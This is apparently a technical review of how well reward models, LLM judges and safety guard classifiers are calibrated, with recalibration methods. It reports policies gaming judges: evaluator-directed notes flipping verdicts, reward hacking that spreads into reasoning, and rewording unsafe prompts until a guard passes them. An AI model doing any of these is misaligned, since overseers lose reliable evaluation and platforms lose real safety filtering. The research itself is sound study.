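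This ordering matters for filtering, because a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answers in a dataset is comparing answers to different prompts. The same reward model chose the better response in 95% of pairs on RM-Bench, where both responses answer the same prompt. The two tests use different data, so the drop from 95% to 71% doesn't isolate the effect of comparing across prompts. Still, high accuracy on same-prompt pairs gives little assurance that one cut-off will separate good data from bad.

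On preference pairs, which match its training, the ordinary reward model beat FxAI-DM. Its Brier score on RM-Bench was 0.079, against 0.160.

### Where the judge's calibration failed

About 100 labels were enough for good calibration in these tests on fixed data, though the training runs used 1,024. The two constants fitted to mathematics answers also improved FxAI-DM's calibration in four other domains, but worsened the softmax judge's calibration in all four.

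| Domain | FxAI-DM's ECE, before and after | Softmax judge's ECE, before and after | Correct when FxAI-DM's raw probability exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096, 0.074 | 0.094, 0.115 | 94% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086, 0.075 | 0.199, 0.300 | 91% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118, 0.088 | 0.100, 0.110 | 76% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162, 0.142 | 0.211, 0.233 | 74% |

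The correction barely helped with code. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest this is because a judge cannot detect that a program will fail a hidden test just by reading it. When the constants were instead fitted to 100 labelled programs, the ECE fell to 0.090.

Calibration also failed on hard mathematics. In a second experiment, the policy trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. FxAI-DM's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The lower base rate probably explains part of this gap, because 36% of the answers used for calibration had been correct. If only the base rate had changed, Elkan's correction from the first section would lower a probability of 0.5 to about 0.27.

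Subtracting the group mean would cancel an overestimate that was equal for every answer, but the judge also separated correct answers from wrong ones less sharply than an answer key does. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, instead of 1 and 0, though these rewards included some partial credit for correct steps. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the same problems with the answer key. This difference is within the noise of a single run, although the policy trained with the judge was also less accurate on the training problems.

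### Tests by outsiders

Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, the company that built FxAI-DM, so independent tests would be stronger evidence, but none seem to have appeared yet. The closest outside evidence is Subramanian's study from Scale AI, which covers 14 decision models from other developers.

The models' ECE on pairs of responses ranged from 0.019 to 0.132, while four judges built on Claude and GPT-5.6 ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. Decision models are therefore not always well calibrated. Subramanian also had the models choose the best of 16 answers to problems with checkable solutions. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a reference answer for the judge to compare with, the top choice was correct for 87% to 93% of the problems. Without a reference answer, the best decision model reached 79%, significantly below the judges that reason before answering.

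Judges that were well calibrated on ordinary responses could still be manipulated. Subramanian edited the wrong response in each pair to include a note addressed to the evaluator. This reversed between 0% and 49% of the judges' correct verdicts. Jev 1.14 had the lowest ECE of all the judges, but the note reversed 23% of its correct verdicts. If a policy happened to produce such a note during training, it would earn a high reward for a wrong answer, and training would then make such notes more common.

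### Why the winning score is too high

Picking the highest score favours answers that the model has overestimated. Suppose each of four answers has a 0.5 chance of being correct, and the model scores each one 0.7 or 0.3 at random. Its errors average zero, but the highest of the four scores is 0.7 unless all four are 0.3, which happens one time in 16. The highest score therefore averages 0.675, although the answer with that score is correct only half the time.

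*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a similar example for changes to an AI system. In it, each change lowers performance by e, and the test that measures this effect has random error with a standard deviation of e. If a developer accepts only the changes that appear to help, those changes appear to raise performance by about half of e on average, which overstates their effect by 1.53e.

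The scores of 0.7 and 0.3 are not calibrated. The first section noted that picking the highest calibrated score from unrelated cases does no harm, but answers to the same prompt are related, and for them even a calibrated score can fail. For example, there might be 1,000 easy prompts and 1,000 hard ones, with every answer scoring either 0.9 or 0.2. An answer has a 90% chance of scoring 0.9 if its prompt is easy and a 10% chance if its prompt is hard. Answers that score 0.9 are correct 95% of the time on easy prompts and 45% of the time on hard ones. Answers that score 0.2 are correct 20% of the time.

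| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per prompt: answers scoring 0.9 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct among them | 855 | 45 | 900 (90%) |
| Best of 16: winners scoring 0.9 | 1,000 | 815 | 1,815 |
| Correct among them | 950 | 367 | 1,317 (73%) |

A score of 0.9 is calibrated when each prompt gets one answer, because nearly all answers with that score come from easy prompts. When each prompt gets 16 attempts, most hard prompts also produce an answer that scores 0.9, and only 73% of the selected answers with that score are correct.

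Selecting the highest-scoring answer still raises overall accuracy from 55% to 68%, because the scores rank the answers to each prompt correctly. But the winning scores average 0.84, so a user who relies on the score to decide whether to check an answer will check too rarely. Calibrating the score on winners chosen from 16 answers would correct this, as long as the number of answers and the mix of prompts stayed the same.

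### When more samples make the answer worse

Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers, known as best-of-n, can also lower accuracy. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe when this happens. Let u be an answer's position in the score ranking for its prompt, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the share of answers at that position that are correct. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

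∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the top of the ranking, and at n = 64 about half of it lies in the top 1%. More samples can therefore reduce accuracy only if Q falls somewhere as u increases, and a fall near the very top matters only when n is large. The formula uses only the ranking of the scores, so recalibrating them with an increasing function cannot change which answer is selected.

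Whether Q falls depends on the distribution of the errors. If a score is true quality plus an independent error from a bell curve, higher scores always indicate better answers. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the quality of the top-scoring answers levels off above the average. The top answers eventually become no better than average only if very large errors are much more common still, as in Student's t-distribution, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error. When bad answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random.

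Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data from a 2024 benchmark, with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, the programming test where FxAI-DM also did badly. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 17 percentage points less accurate than choosing one at random. With the much larger Nemotron-340B, it was 8 points less accurate. Newer reward models may do better.

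For these six combinations, using half the data to choose a limit on n raised accuracy on the other half by an average of 9 points over best-of-32. The usual measure, how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly, predicted the failures about as well as the new measure of the top of the ranking. Neither measure can rule out a fall in accuracy with more than the 32 answers tested.

### Training against the score

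Reward over-optimisation occurs when training or selection keeps raising a reward model's score while true quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described it in 2022 in a paper that became the standard early reference.

Best-of-n limits the damage because every answer comes from the original model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original model's, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. If the original model produces a trick that fools the judge once in 1,000 answers, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain it. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit and can turn a rare trick into the policy's usual answer.

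Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model's score alone, the score kept rising, but performance on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Patterns that raised the score spread to most responses, and even to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score directly.

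As a remedy, Baldo and colleagues have a language model read the policy's answers during training and write penalties for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. With these penalties, the policy could train for longer before its performance declined and did better on the benchmarks, even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found.

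FxAI-DM showed no such decline, but its policy trained for only 100 steps, on questions with a definite right answer. That result is weak evidence about longer training or about tasks such as counselling, where the judge has to estimate quality instead of correctness.

### Scores for unfinished answers

A process reward model scores the steps of an unfinished solution. According to *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), such a score should represent the probability that a particular language model, continuing from that point, will reach a correct final answer. A stronger model may recover from a mistake that a weaker one would not, so a score calibrated for one model can be wrong for another.

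The same paper finds that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success. This matters when the score determines how many attempts to make, but does no harm when the score only ranks partial solutions. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a predicted p of 0.5, five attempts should give at least a 95% chance. If the true p is 0.2, five attempts give 67%, and reaching 95% takes 14. The developer would therefore make too few attempts on the hardest problems.

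*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses a process reward model's internal activations to estimate a range of plausible success probabilities for each case. On mathematics problems, this substantially improved calibration for process reward models that already ranked solutions reliably. It also generally improved results when the scores were used to set the number of attempts.

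Overestimates do more harm than underestimates here, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) measures them separately with a "Positive Brier" score, which counts only predictions above the observed success rate. A model that always predicts zero gets a perfect Positive Brier score, so the score is not strictly proper and is useful only alongside the ordinary Brier score, which the paper also reports.

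A solution can also reach the right answer despite a wrong step, so judging whether a step is correct differs from predicting whether the solution will succeed. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested judgments of step correctness on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error. With 100 labelled solutions for calibration, FxAI-DM scored 0.772 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a dedicated process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.722. After calibration, both had an ECE of about 0.01 on individual steps, so FxAI-DM's advantage came from separating right steps from wrong ones rather than from better calibration. FxAI-DM is also nearly four times as large as the process reward model.

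The judge's estimate of where the first error occurs was then used to give failed answers partial credit. An answer key gives no signal when all eight attempts at a problem fail, but partial credit can still favour the attempt that went furthest before its first error. On the hard problems, adding this credit to the answer key produced a policy with 75.7% accuracy on MATH500, against 75.3% for the answer key alone, a difference that could easily be noise.

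## How do safety classifier scores behave under a new policy, population or threshold?

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, scores text for violations of a content policy. Many guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and their score is the probability of "unsafe". A platform that adopts one usually has different users and rules than the developer expected, and weighs missed violations against false alarms differently. If only the share of harmful messages differs, a formula can correct the scores. If the rules differ, the platform needs new labels. If it weighs the two errors differently, it needs scores that are accurate around a threshold the developer may never have tested.

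### When harmful messages are rarer

Elkan's base-rate correction from the first section follows from Bayes' rule. Write π for the base rate where the scores are calibrated and π′ for the base rate on the new platform. The odds that a message with score s is harmful are

P(harmful | s) / P(harmless | s) = [P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)] × π/(1 − π).

The factor in square brackets compares how often harmful and harmless messages get the score s. It is the same on both platforms if harmful messages look the same on both, and harmless ones do too. Only the last factor changes, so

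new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose the scores are calibrated on a platform where half the messages are harmful. A score of 0.9 then means the odds that a message is harmful are 9 to 1. If 1% of messages on a new platform are harmful, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/99. The odds for a message with the same score fall to 9/99, which is a probability of about 0.08.

Counting messages gives the same answer. Suppose 9% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones get a score of 0.9.

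| Messages on the platform | Harmful, scored 0.9 | Harmless, scored 0.9 | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 harmful, 9,900 harmless | 9 | 99 | 8% |

On the second platform, the threshold on the uncorrected scores rises from 0.1 to 0.92 for the review team from the first section, and from 0.9 to 0.999 for the blocking team. Even the review team should therefore skip a message scored 0.9.

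The correction also requires an estimate of the new base rate. If a platform labels 1,000 random messages and finds that ten are harmful, the true base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. A message that scores 0.9 then has a probability of being harmful between 0.04 and 0.14, so the review team still doesn't know whether to read it. Some platforms can't label their messages at all. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes AI services whose privacy commitments prevent people from reading what users write.

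Public benchmarks often contain a far higher share of harmful text than real platforms do. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own labels as ground truth. Roughly half the items were harmful. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% of the harmless items and missed 9% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

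To compare models at other base rates, Hu uses

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The table applies this formula to both models and to a platform that flags nothing.

| | Half harmful, λ = 1 | 5% harmful, λ = 1 | 5% harmful, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
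| Flag nothing | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Hu prefers OLMo-2-7B when at most 5% of messages are harmful. But if a false alarm is as bad as a missed harmful message, the platform would do even better to flag nothing, because only about 20% of the messages OLMo-2-7B flagged would be harmful. Some of the benchmarks include harmless messages designed to look harmful, so false alarms are probably less common in ordinary traffic.

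### When the messages look different

On a forum for nurses, harmless messages mention injuries and drug doses. A classifier trained on general chat may give them high scores, and correcting for the base rate won't fix this, because the distribution of scores among harmless messages, P(s | harmless), has changed.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of 13 guard models on seven public datasets, again using the datasets' own labels. One of the models, WildGuard, had an ECE of 0.02 on one set of model responses and 0.24 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

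The choice of benchmarks can change which guard looks better calibrated. Llama Guard 3 has a lower average ECE than WildGuard on Lek and colleagues' benchmarks (0.095 against 0.109) but a higher one on Hu's (0.155 against 0.092). WildGuard's training data overlaps with one of Hu's benchmarks, which may have helped it there. The datasets also differ in base rates and definitions of harm, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the messages themselves.

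Faulkner and colleagues trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guard's decision was correct, using the labels in 13 datasets as ground truth. They tested each model on a dataset left out of its training. The estimates often still separated correct decisions from wrong ones, but their calibration got worse. A shift in population can therefore affect both a guard and a model that checks it.

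### A new policy changes the label

Suppose a platform bans insults and threats, and its classifier is perfectly calibrated for that policy. A crude insult and a credible threat can both score 0.9. A second platform that bans only threats would almost certainly allow the insult and prohibit the threat. No formula based only on these scores can separate the two messages, because the scores are equal.

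A score for the old policy can still limit the rate of violations under the new one. Every threat also violates the old, broader policy, so if the messages come from the original population, at most 2% of those scored 0.02 are threats. The second platform can use low scores to rule messages out, but it can't conclude much from high ones. For a platform whose policy is broader than the original, the score is instead a minimum, so a high score guarantees a high rate of violations but a low score doesn't rule one out.

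Hu's results for guard models show how much the policy matters. The averages below leave out a benchmark of moral judgements, which these models aren't meant to make.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

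ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. It missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories of harm. Many of those misses may be correct decisions under ShieldGemma's policy.

The benchmark labels are also open to dispute. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks according to the stated policies. On most benchmarks, their labels differed from the originals on at most two items. On Aegis, they differed on about four or five, although the two models almost always gave the same label as each other. A classifier that followed the written policy perfectly could therefore look miscalibrated on Aegis.

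A platform that uses a general-purpose model can write a new policy into the prompt instead of training a new classifier. But rewording the prompt can change the model's decisions even when the policy stays the same. When Hu paraphrased the instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark fell from 97% to 49%. When he swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo-2-7B's false-alarm rate on moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such changes. A platform that edits its prompt should still test the edited version as it would a new classifier.

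A guard's score for a response can also depend on the prompt, even when the guard is asked to judge only the response. Lek and colleagues tested this by pairing each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses that Qwen3Guard called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points, and WildGuard's share rose by 31. ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for prompts and responses, showed no change. If a developer used Qwen3Guard's scores to compare two chatbots' responses, differences in what users ask each chatbot would affect the result.

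### The risk of an unfinished response

Judging a response before it is complete changes the label again, because the label now depends on what the language model will write next. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) define the risk of a partial response as the probability that its continuation will produce an unsafe full response. To estimate this probability, they have the language model continue from the same point 16 times. A separate judge model, CalibEval, classifies each full response, and the training target is the share classified as unsafe.

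At each step, ProbGuard receives the language model's probabilities for its 50 most likely tokens (short pieces of text), not only the token the model chose. ProbGuard is trained with log loss on risks estimated from 16 sampled continuations per case. Each estimate is rough, since all 16 continuations are safe 44% of the time when the true risk is 0.05. But because log loss is proper, these random errors average out over many similar cases.

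ProbGuard's Brier score was 0.014 after ten tokens of output from the language model Qwen3-8B, on prompts from one safety dataset. Qwen3Guard-stream, a guard designed for partial responses, scored 0.115, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.401. Huang and colleagues compare each prediction with the estimated risk instead of a single safe-or-unsafe outcome. This removes most of the p(1 − p) term described in the first section, so the scores aren't comparable with ordinary Brier scores.

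The comparison favours ProbGuard, because its training targets and the test's ground truth come from the same procedure and judge. Llama Guard 3 was built to classify the text it is given. A response with nothing harmful in its first ten tokens may be safe by that standard and still have a high risk of becoming unsafe.

The ground truth also includes the judge's mistakes. On responses with dataset labels, CalibEval identified 94.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. If it makes errors at the same rates on continuations, a true risk of 0 becomes an average target of 0.058, and a true risk of 1 becomes 0.944. A platform that stops any response with a risk above 0.05 could then stop nearly everything. The choice of judge matters a great deal, since GPT-5 flagged 41% of the responses labeled safe.

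### The same scores at another threshold

A new threshold can expose errors in the scores that didn't matter at the old one, even though the messages and labels stay the same. Developers often tune and test a safety classifier at a threshold of 0.5, where scores of 0.6 and 0.99 lead to the same decision. The test therefore doesn't show whether 99% of the messages that score 0.99 are unsafe.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine guard models, including three versions of Llama Guard and two of Aegis, on 12 benchmarks. It compared the guards' confidence on both user messages and model outputs with the benchmark labels, and found that the guards tended to be overconfident.

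Lek and colleagues found the same problem in newer guards that classify well. Their results include two measures of classification, F1 and AUPRC. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags) at a threshold of 0.5. AUPRC summarises precision over all thresholds and depends only on the order of the scores.

| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
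|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.773 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.64 |
| Constant score of 0.5 | | | | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has a worse ECE than WildGuard or LLaDA-Guard. Llama Guard 4's Brier score is about half that of a constant score of 0.5, but its log loss is more than twice as high. Log loss gives far more weight to extreme thresholds than the Brier score does, so this pattern indicates a number of very confident mistakes. In Hu's tests, all six general-purpose models had a higher log loss than the 0.69 that a constant score of 0.5 gets.

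Lek and colleagues also counted wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence. These are harmless texts scored above 0.9, which the blocking team would block, and harmful texts scored below 0.1, which the review team would skip. Raising the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would not prevent any of these wrong blocks. Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these confident errors than LLaDA-Guard.

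Lek and colleagues developed LLaDA-Guard, a guard that hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. Its raw score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and the sigmoid of that difference is its probability that the text is unsafe. Other guards learn to predict a one-word verdict and can rely on a few telling phrases.

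This conversion assumes that half of all texts are unsafe, as in LLaDA-Guard's training data. A platform where 1% are unsafe should first add log(1/99), or about −4.6, to the raw score. Lek and colleagues also used the same model weights to predict the verdict directly and got lower AUPRC and F1. They don't report calibration for that version, so the reconstruction method may not be the only reason for LLaDA-Guard's lower ECE.

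An ECE based on confidence can also hide errors that matter at a particular threshold. Both Hu and Lek and colleagues compare the guard's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. Suppose 100 messages score 0.8 and 60 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.2 and none are harmful. The guard is 80% confident in every verdict and right about 160 of the 200 messages, so this ECE is zero. But a platform with a threshold of 0.7 would act on the first group, even though the true frequency of harm in that group, 0.6, is below the threshold.

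Some platforms use a threshold on confidence to decide which messages a person should check. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs of the general-purpose models Hu tested, 0.127, but it was a poor choice for this purpose. When Hu removed the half of the items it was least confident about, its error rate fell only from 32% to 25%. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, 0.168, but its error rate fell from 17% to 8%. The benefit of a threshold depends on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee.

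Strict thresholds are hard to test with few harmless examples. Safety-Flag has about 700, so even if a guard flagged none of them at a threshold of 0.999, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or 4,000 wrong removals per million harmless messages.

### What providers tell developers

Moderation services use similar scales for different quantities.

OpenAI has changed how it describes its moderation scores. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes earlier documentation that told developers not to interpret the scores as probabilities. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (Kivlichan, 2024) says the new model's scores more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. OpenAI's forum announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, adds that developers'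 thresholds should work very similarly with future models.

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a category. It warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model, and advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC for each of 13 categories, from 0.64 for threatening harassment to 0.95 for sexual content, but no measure of calibration. A developer who wants to use the scores as probabilities therefore has to check their calibration on labelled messages.

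AWS's *Score definitions*, by contrast, describes a severity score that measures how closely content matches the definition of a safety check. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of such messages are violations. The score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so thresholds between 0.8 and 1 all flag the same messages, and a developer can't use them to fine-tune the false alarm rate.

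Sightengine's *What do the confidence scores returned by the API mean?* explains that an image score reflects the model's confidence that the image contains the content it is meant to detect, while a text score reflects how likely it is that someone would find the text problematic. The text score therefore predicts readers' reactions, not whether the text breaks a platform's rules. Sightengine suggests setting a threshold for each category.

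A developer in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* asks whether a score of 50% for sexual content means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. If the score is the probability that an image belongs in the category, it doesn't measure how explicit the image is. The score could be near 100% for a mild image or near 50% for an extreme one.

OpenAI's guide includes a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence. The score is reasonable because OpenAI's violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, but a film site that allows such scenes shouldn't remove the frame.

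A score of 0 can also mean that the model didn't assess the input for that category. Some of OpenAI's categories, including sexual content involving minors, apply only to text, and according to the guide, an image sent without text gets a 0 for them. A filter that interprets this 0 as a probability would treat the image as safe.

Software built on a moderation service can change the meaning of the service's scores again. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a tool that rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. Using one threshold for every category implies that the harm of missing a violation, relative to that of rejecting acceptable content, is the same for threats as for graphic violence. Even if each score is an accurate probability, the highest one can understate the chance that the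 content violates at least one category. If two categories never overlap and each scores 0.45, that chance is 0.9, but the highest score is below the threshold. The tool lets developers pin the version of OpenAI's model so that an upgrade doesn't change the scores without their knowledge.

### Moderation scores as research data

Lek and colleagues note that researchers use guard models to score attacks on language models and to measure how often models refuse requests. In their own study, for example, they replaced risky words in unsafe prompts until Qwen3Guard judged the result safe or they reached a limit on changes. They report that their best method succeeded for 60.7% of prompts. But they had also found that Qwen3Guard makes many confident errors, and repeated attempts give it more chances to make one. If a guard wrongly accepts 10% of unsafe texts and its errors are independent, at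 least one of five attempts would pass 41% of the time.

Counting flagged messages is also a poor way to measure how common harm is. The expected share of flagged messages is

π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

At the error rates Hu's tests found, WildGuard would flag 13.9% of messages in a collection where 1% are harmful and 14.6% in one where 2% are harmful. A researcher comparing the two could overlook that the share of harmful messages had doubled. Researchers can correct the estimate by solving the formula for π, but only if the error rates are the same in the new data. They therefore need to label a sample from each collection they compare.

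### Filtering data and acting against accounts

OpenAI's guide suggests using moderation results to filter content, route requests to review or intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. Each of these uses needs a different probability.

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive people away from a conversation. It recommends using toxicity scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators and let readers hide comments. A developer filtering training data for a language model needs to know whether a text is unsuitable for training. If the developer used the same scores, the filter might remove court records and dialogue from novels, which can contain the same words as toxic comments but drive no one out of a discussion.

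Acting against an account requires judging a person from many messages. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends 200 harmless messages has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. But the errors are often related, because people return to the same topics and write in the same style. A nurse who often describes injuries may collect many flags, while most other users get none.

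If the classifier misreads the nurse's messages for the same reason, multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly overstate the evidence against her or him. Suppose three messages each have a 0.1 chance of being harmless. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are harmless is 0.001, but if the errors share a cause, that chance could be close to 0.1. Calibration on single messages can't distinguish these cases, so a platform that suspends accounts would need to test its suspension rule on labelled accounts.

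## What can recalibration repair?

Recalibration gives a trained model better probabilities without retraining it. It fits a map from the model's scores to probabilities, using labelled cases that the model didn't train on. The map can correct scores that are too high or too low, but cases with the same score will also get the same probability.

### Three ways to fit the map

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the three standard recalibration methods. Below, z is the model's raw score before the sigmoid.

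| Method | New probability | What the fit chooses | Scoring rule the fit minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | sigmoid(z/T) | One number, T | Log loss |
| Platt scaling | sigmoid(az + b) | Two numbers, a and b | Log loss |
| Isotonic regression | A step function of z that never falls | The position and height of every step | Brier score |

Suppose the labelled set contains 100 messages with a raw score of 1, of which 20 are harmful, and 100 with a raw score of 4, of which 80 are harmful. The sigmoid turns these raw scores into 0.73 and 0.98, both too high. Platt scaling has two numbers to choose and two frequencies to match, so its log loss is lowest when it matches both exactly:

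a + b = log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386

4a + b = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386.

The solution is a = 0.924 and b = −2.310. For a new message with a raw score of z = 3, az + b is 0.462, and applying the sigmoid gives a recalibrated probability of 0.61. The uncorrected probability was 0.95, so the blocking team would have removed a message that it should leave up.

Temperature scaling can't repair these scores. Dividing a positive raw score by T leaves it positive, so the new probability stays above one half, even for the messages that are harmful only 20% of the time. The best temperature here is about 4.4, which gives probabilities of 0.56 and 0.71. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at the best temperature, the average log loss equals the loss we would expect if the model's probabilities were correct. Both are 0.64 in this example, although neither probability is right.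 Temperature scaling also can't make the base-rate correction from the previous section, which adds a constant to the log-odds, but Platt scaling can do this through b.

Isotonic regression usually uses an algorithm called pool adjacent violators. It sorts the cases by score and takes each case's outcome as its first estimate. Wherever a higher score has a lower estimate, it merges the neighbours and gives them their average outcome. Six messages with the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, in order of score, get the probabilities 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

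Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove that this method's solution minimises every regular proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. This includes rules that count errors at only one threshold. Under any proper rule, the best single probability for a merged group is its observed frequency, and the merging depends only on those frequencies. The choice of rule mattered in speaker recognition because a straight line couldn't fit every threshold, a trade-off that a free increasing curve avoids.

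Brümmer and Doddington caution that this holds only for the data used in the fit. In the example, two messages got a probability of 1 because both happened to be harmful. If a later message also gets a probability of 1 but is harmless, the log loss is infinite.

The more flexible methods need more labels. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, where its ECE was 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.3% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling with about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, raised the ECE to 25.5%. On film reviews with only two classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% and isotonic regression reduced it to 1.7%.

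Recalibration can fail even when it fits only one parameter, the temperature. If the model makes no mistakes on a small labelled set, lowering the temperature always reduces the log loss, so the fit pushes every probability to 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either adding a slight penalty to the fit or not allowing a temperature below 1, so that the correction can't make the model more confident.

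### The order of cases stays the same

A strictly increasing map preserves the order of scores, including ties, so it doesn't change the AUC or which cases share a score. Refinement depends only on how cases are grouped by score and on each group's observed frequency, so it doesn't change either. Sun, Song and Hero (2023) note in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* that any one-to-one map leaves refinement unchanged. Isotonic regression can reduce refinement, because its flat steps merge scores that used to differ, but it can't increase it.

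With three or more classes, temperature scaling preserves each case's most likely class but can change how the cases rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives one case probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At a temperature of 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.50 and 0.63, so the second case now has the more confident prediction.

As the first section explained, applying the usual threshold to a calibrated score gives the best decisions possible from that score alone. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that moving the threshold on the old scores works just as well as recalibrating them if the observed frequency never falls as the score rises. Moving the threshold also worked as well as recalibration in the robot-push experiment. Finding the right threshold takes the same labelled data as recalibrating.

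They also calculate what recalibration is worth to a user with a threshold t and error costs a and m. At a score whose observed frequency is c, the gain per case is

(a + m) × |c − t|

if the old score was on the wrong side of the threshold, and zero otherwise. In the first section, the blocking team trusted a score of 0.95 when the frequency was 0.85. The formula gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per message, or 50 for the 100 messages, which is exactly what the corrected scores saved.

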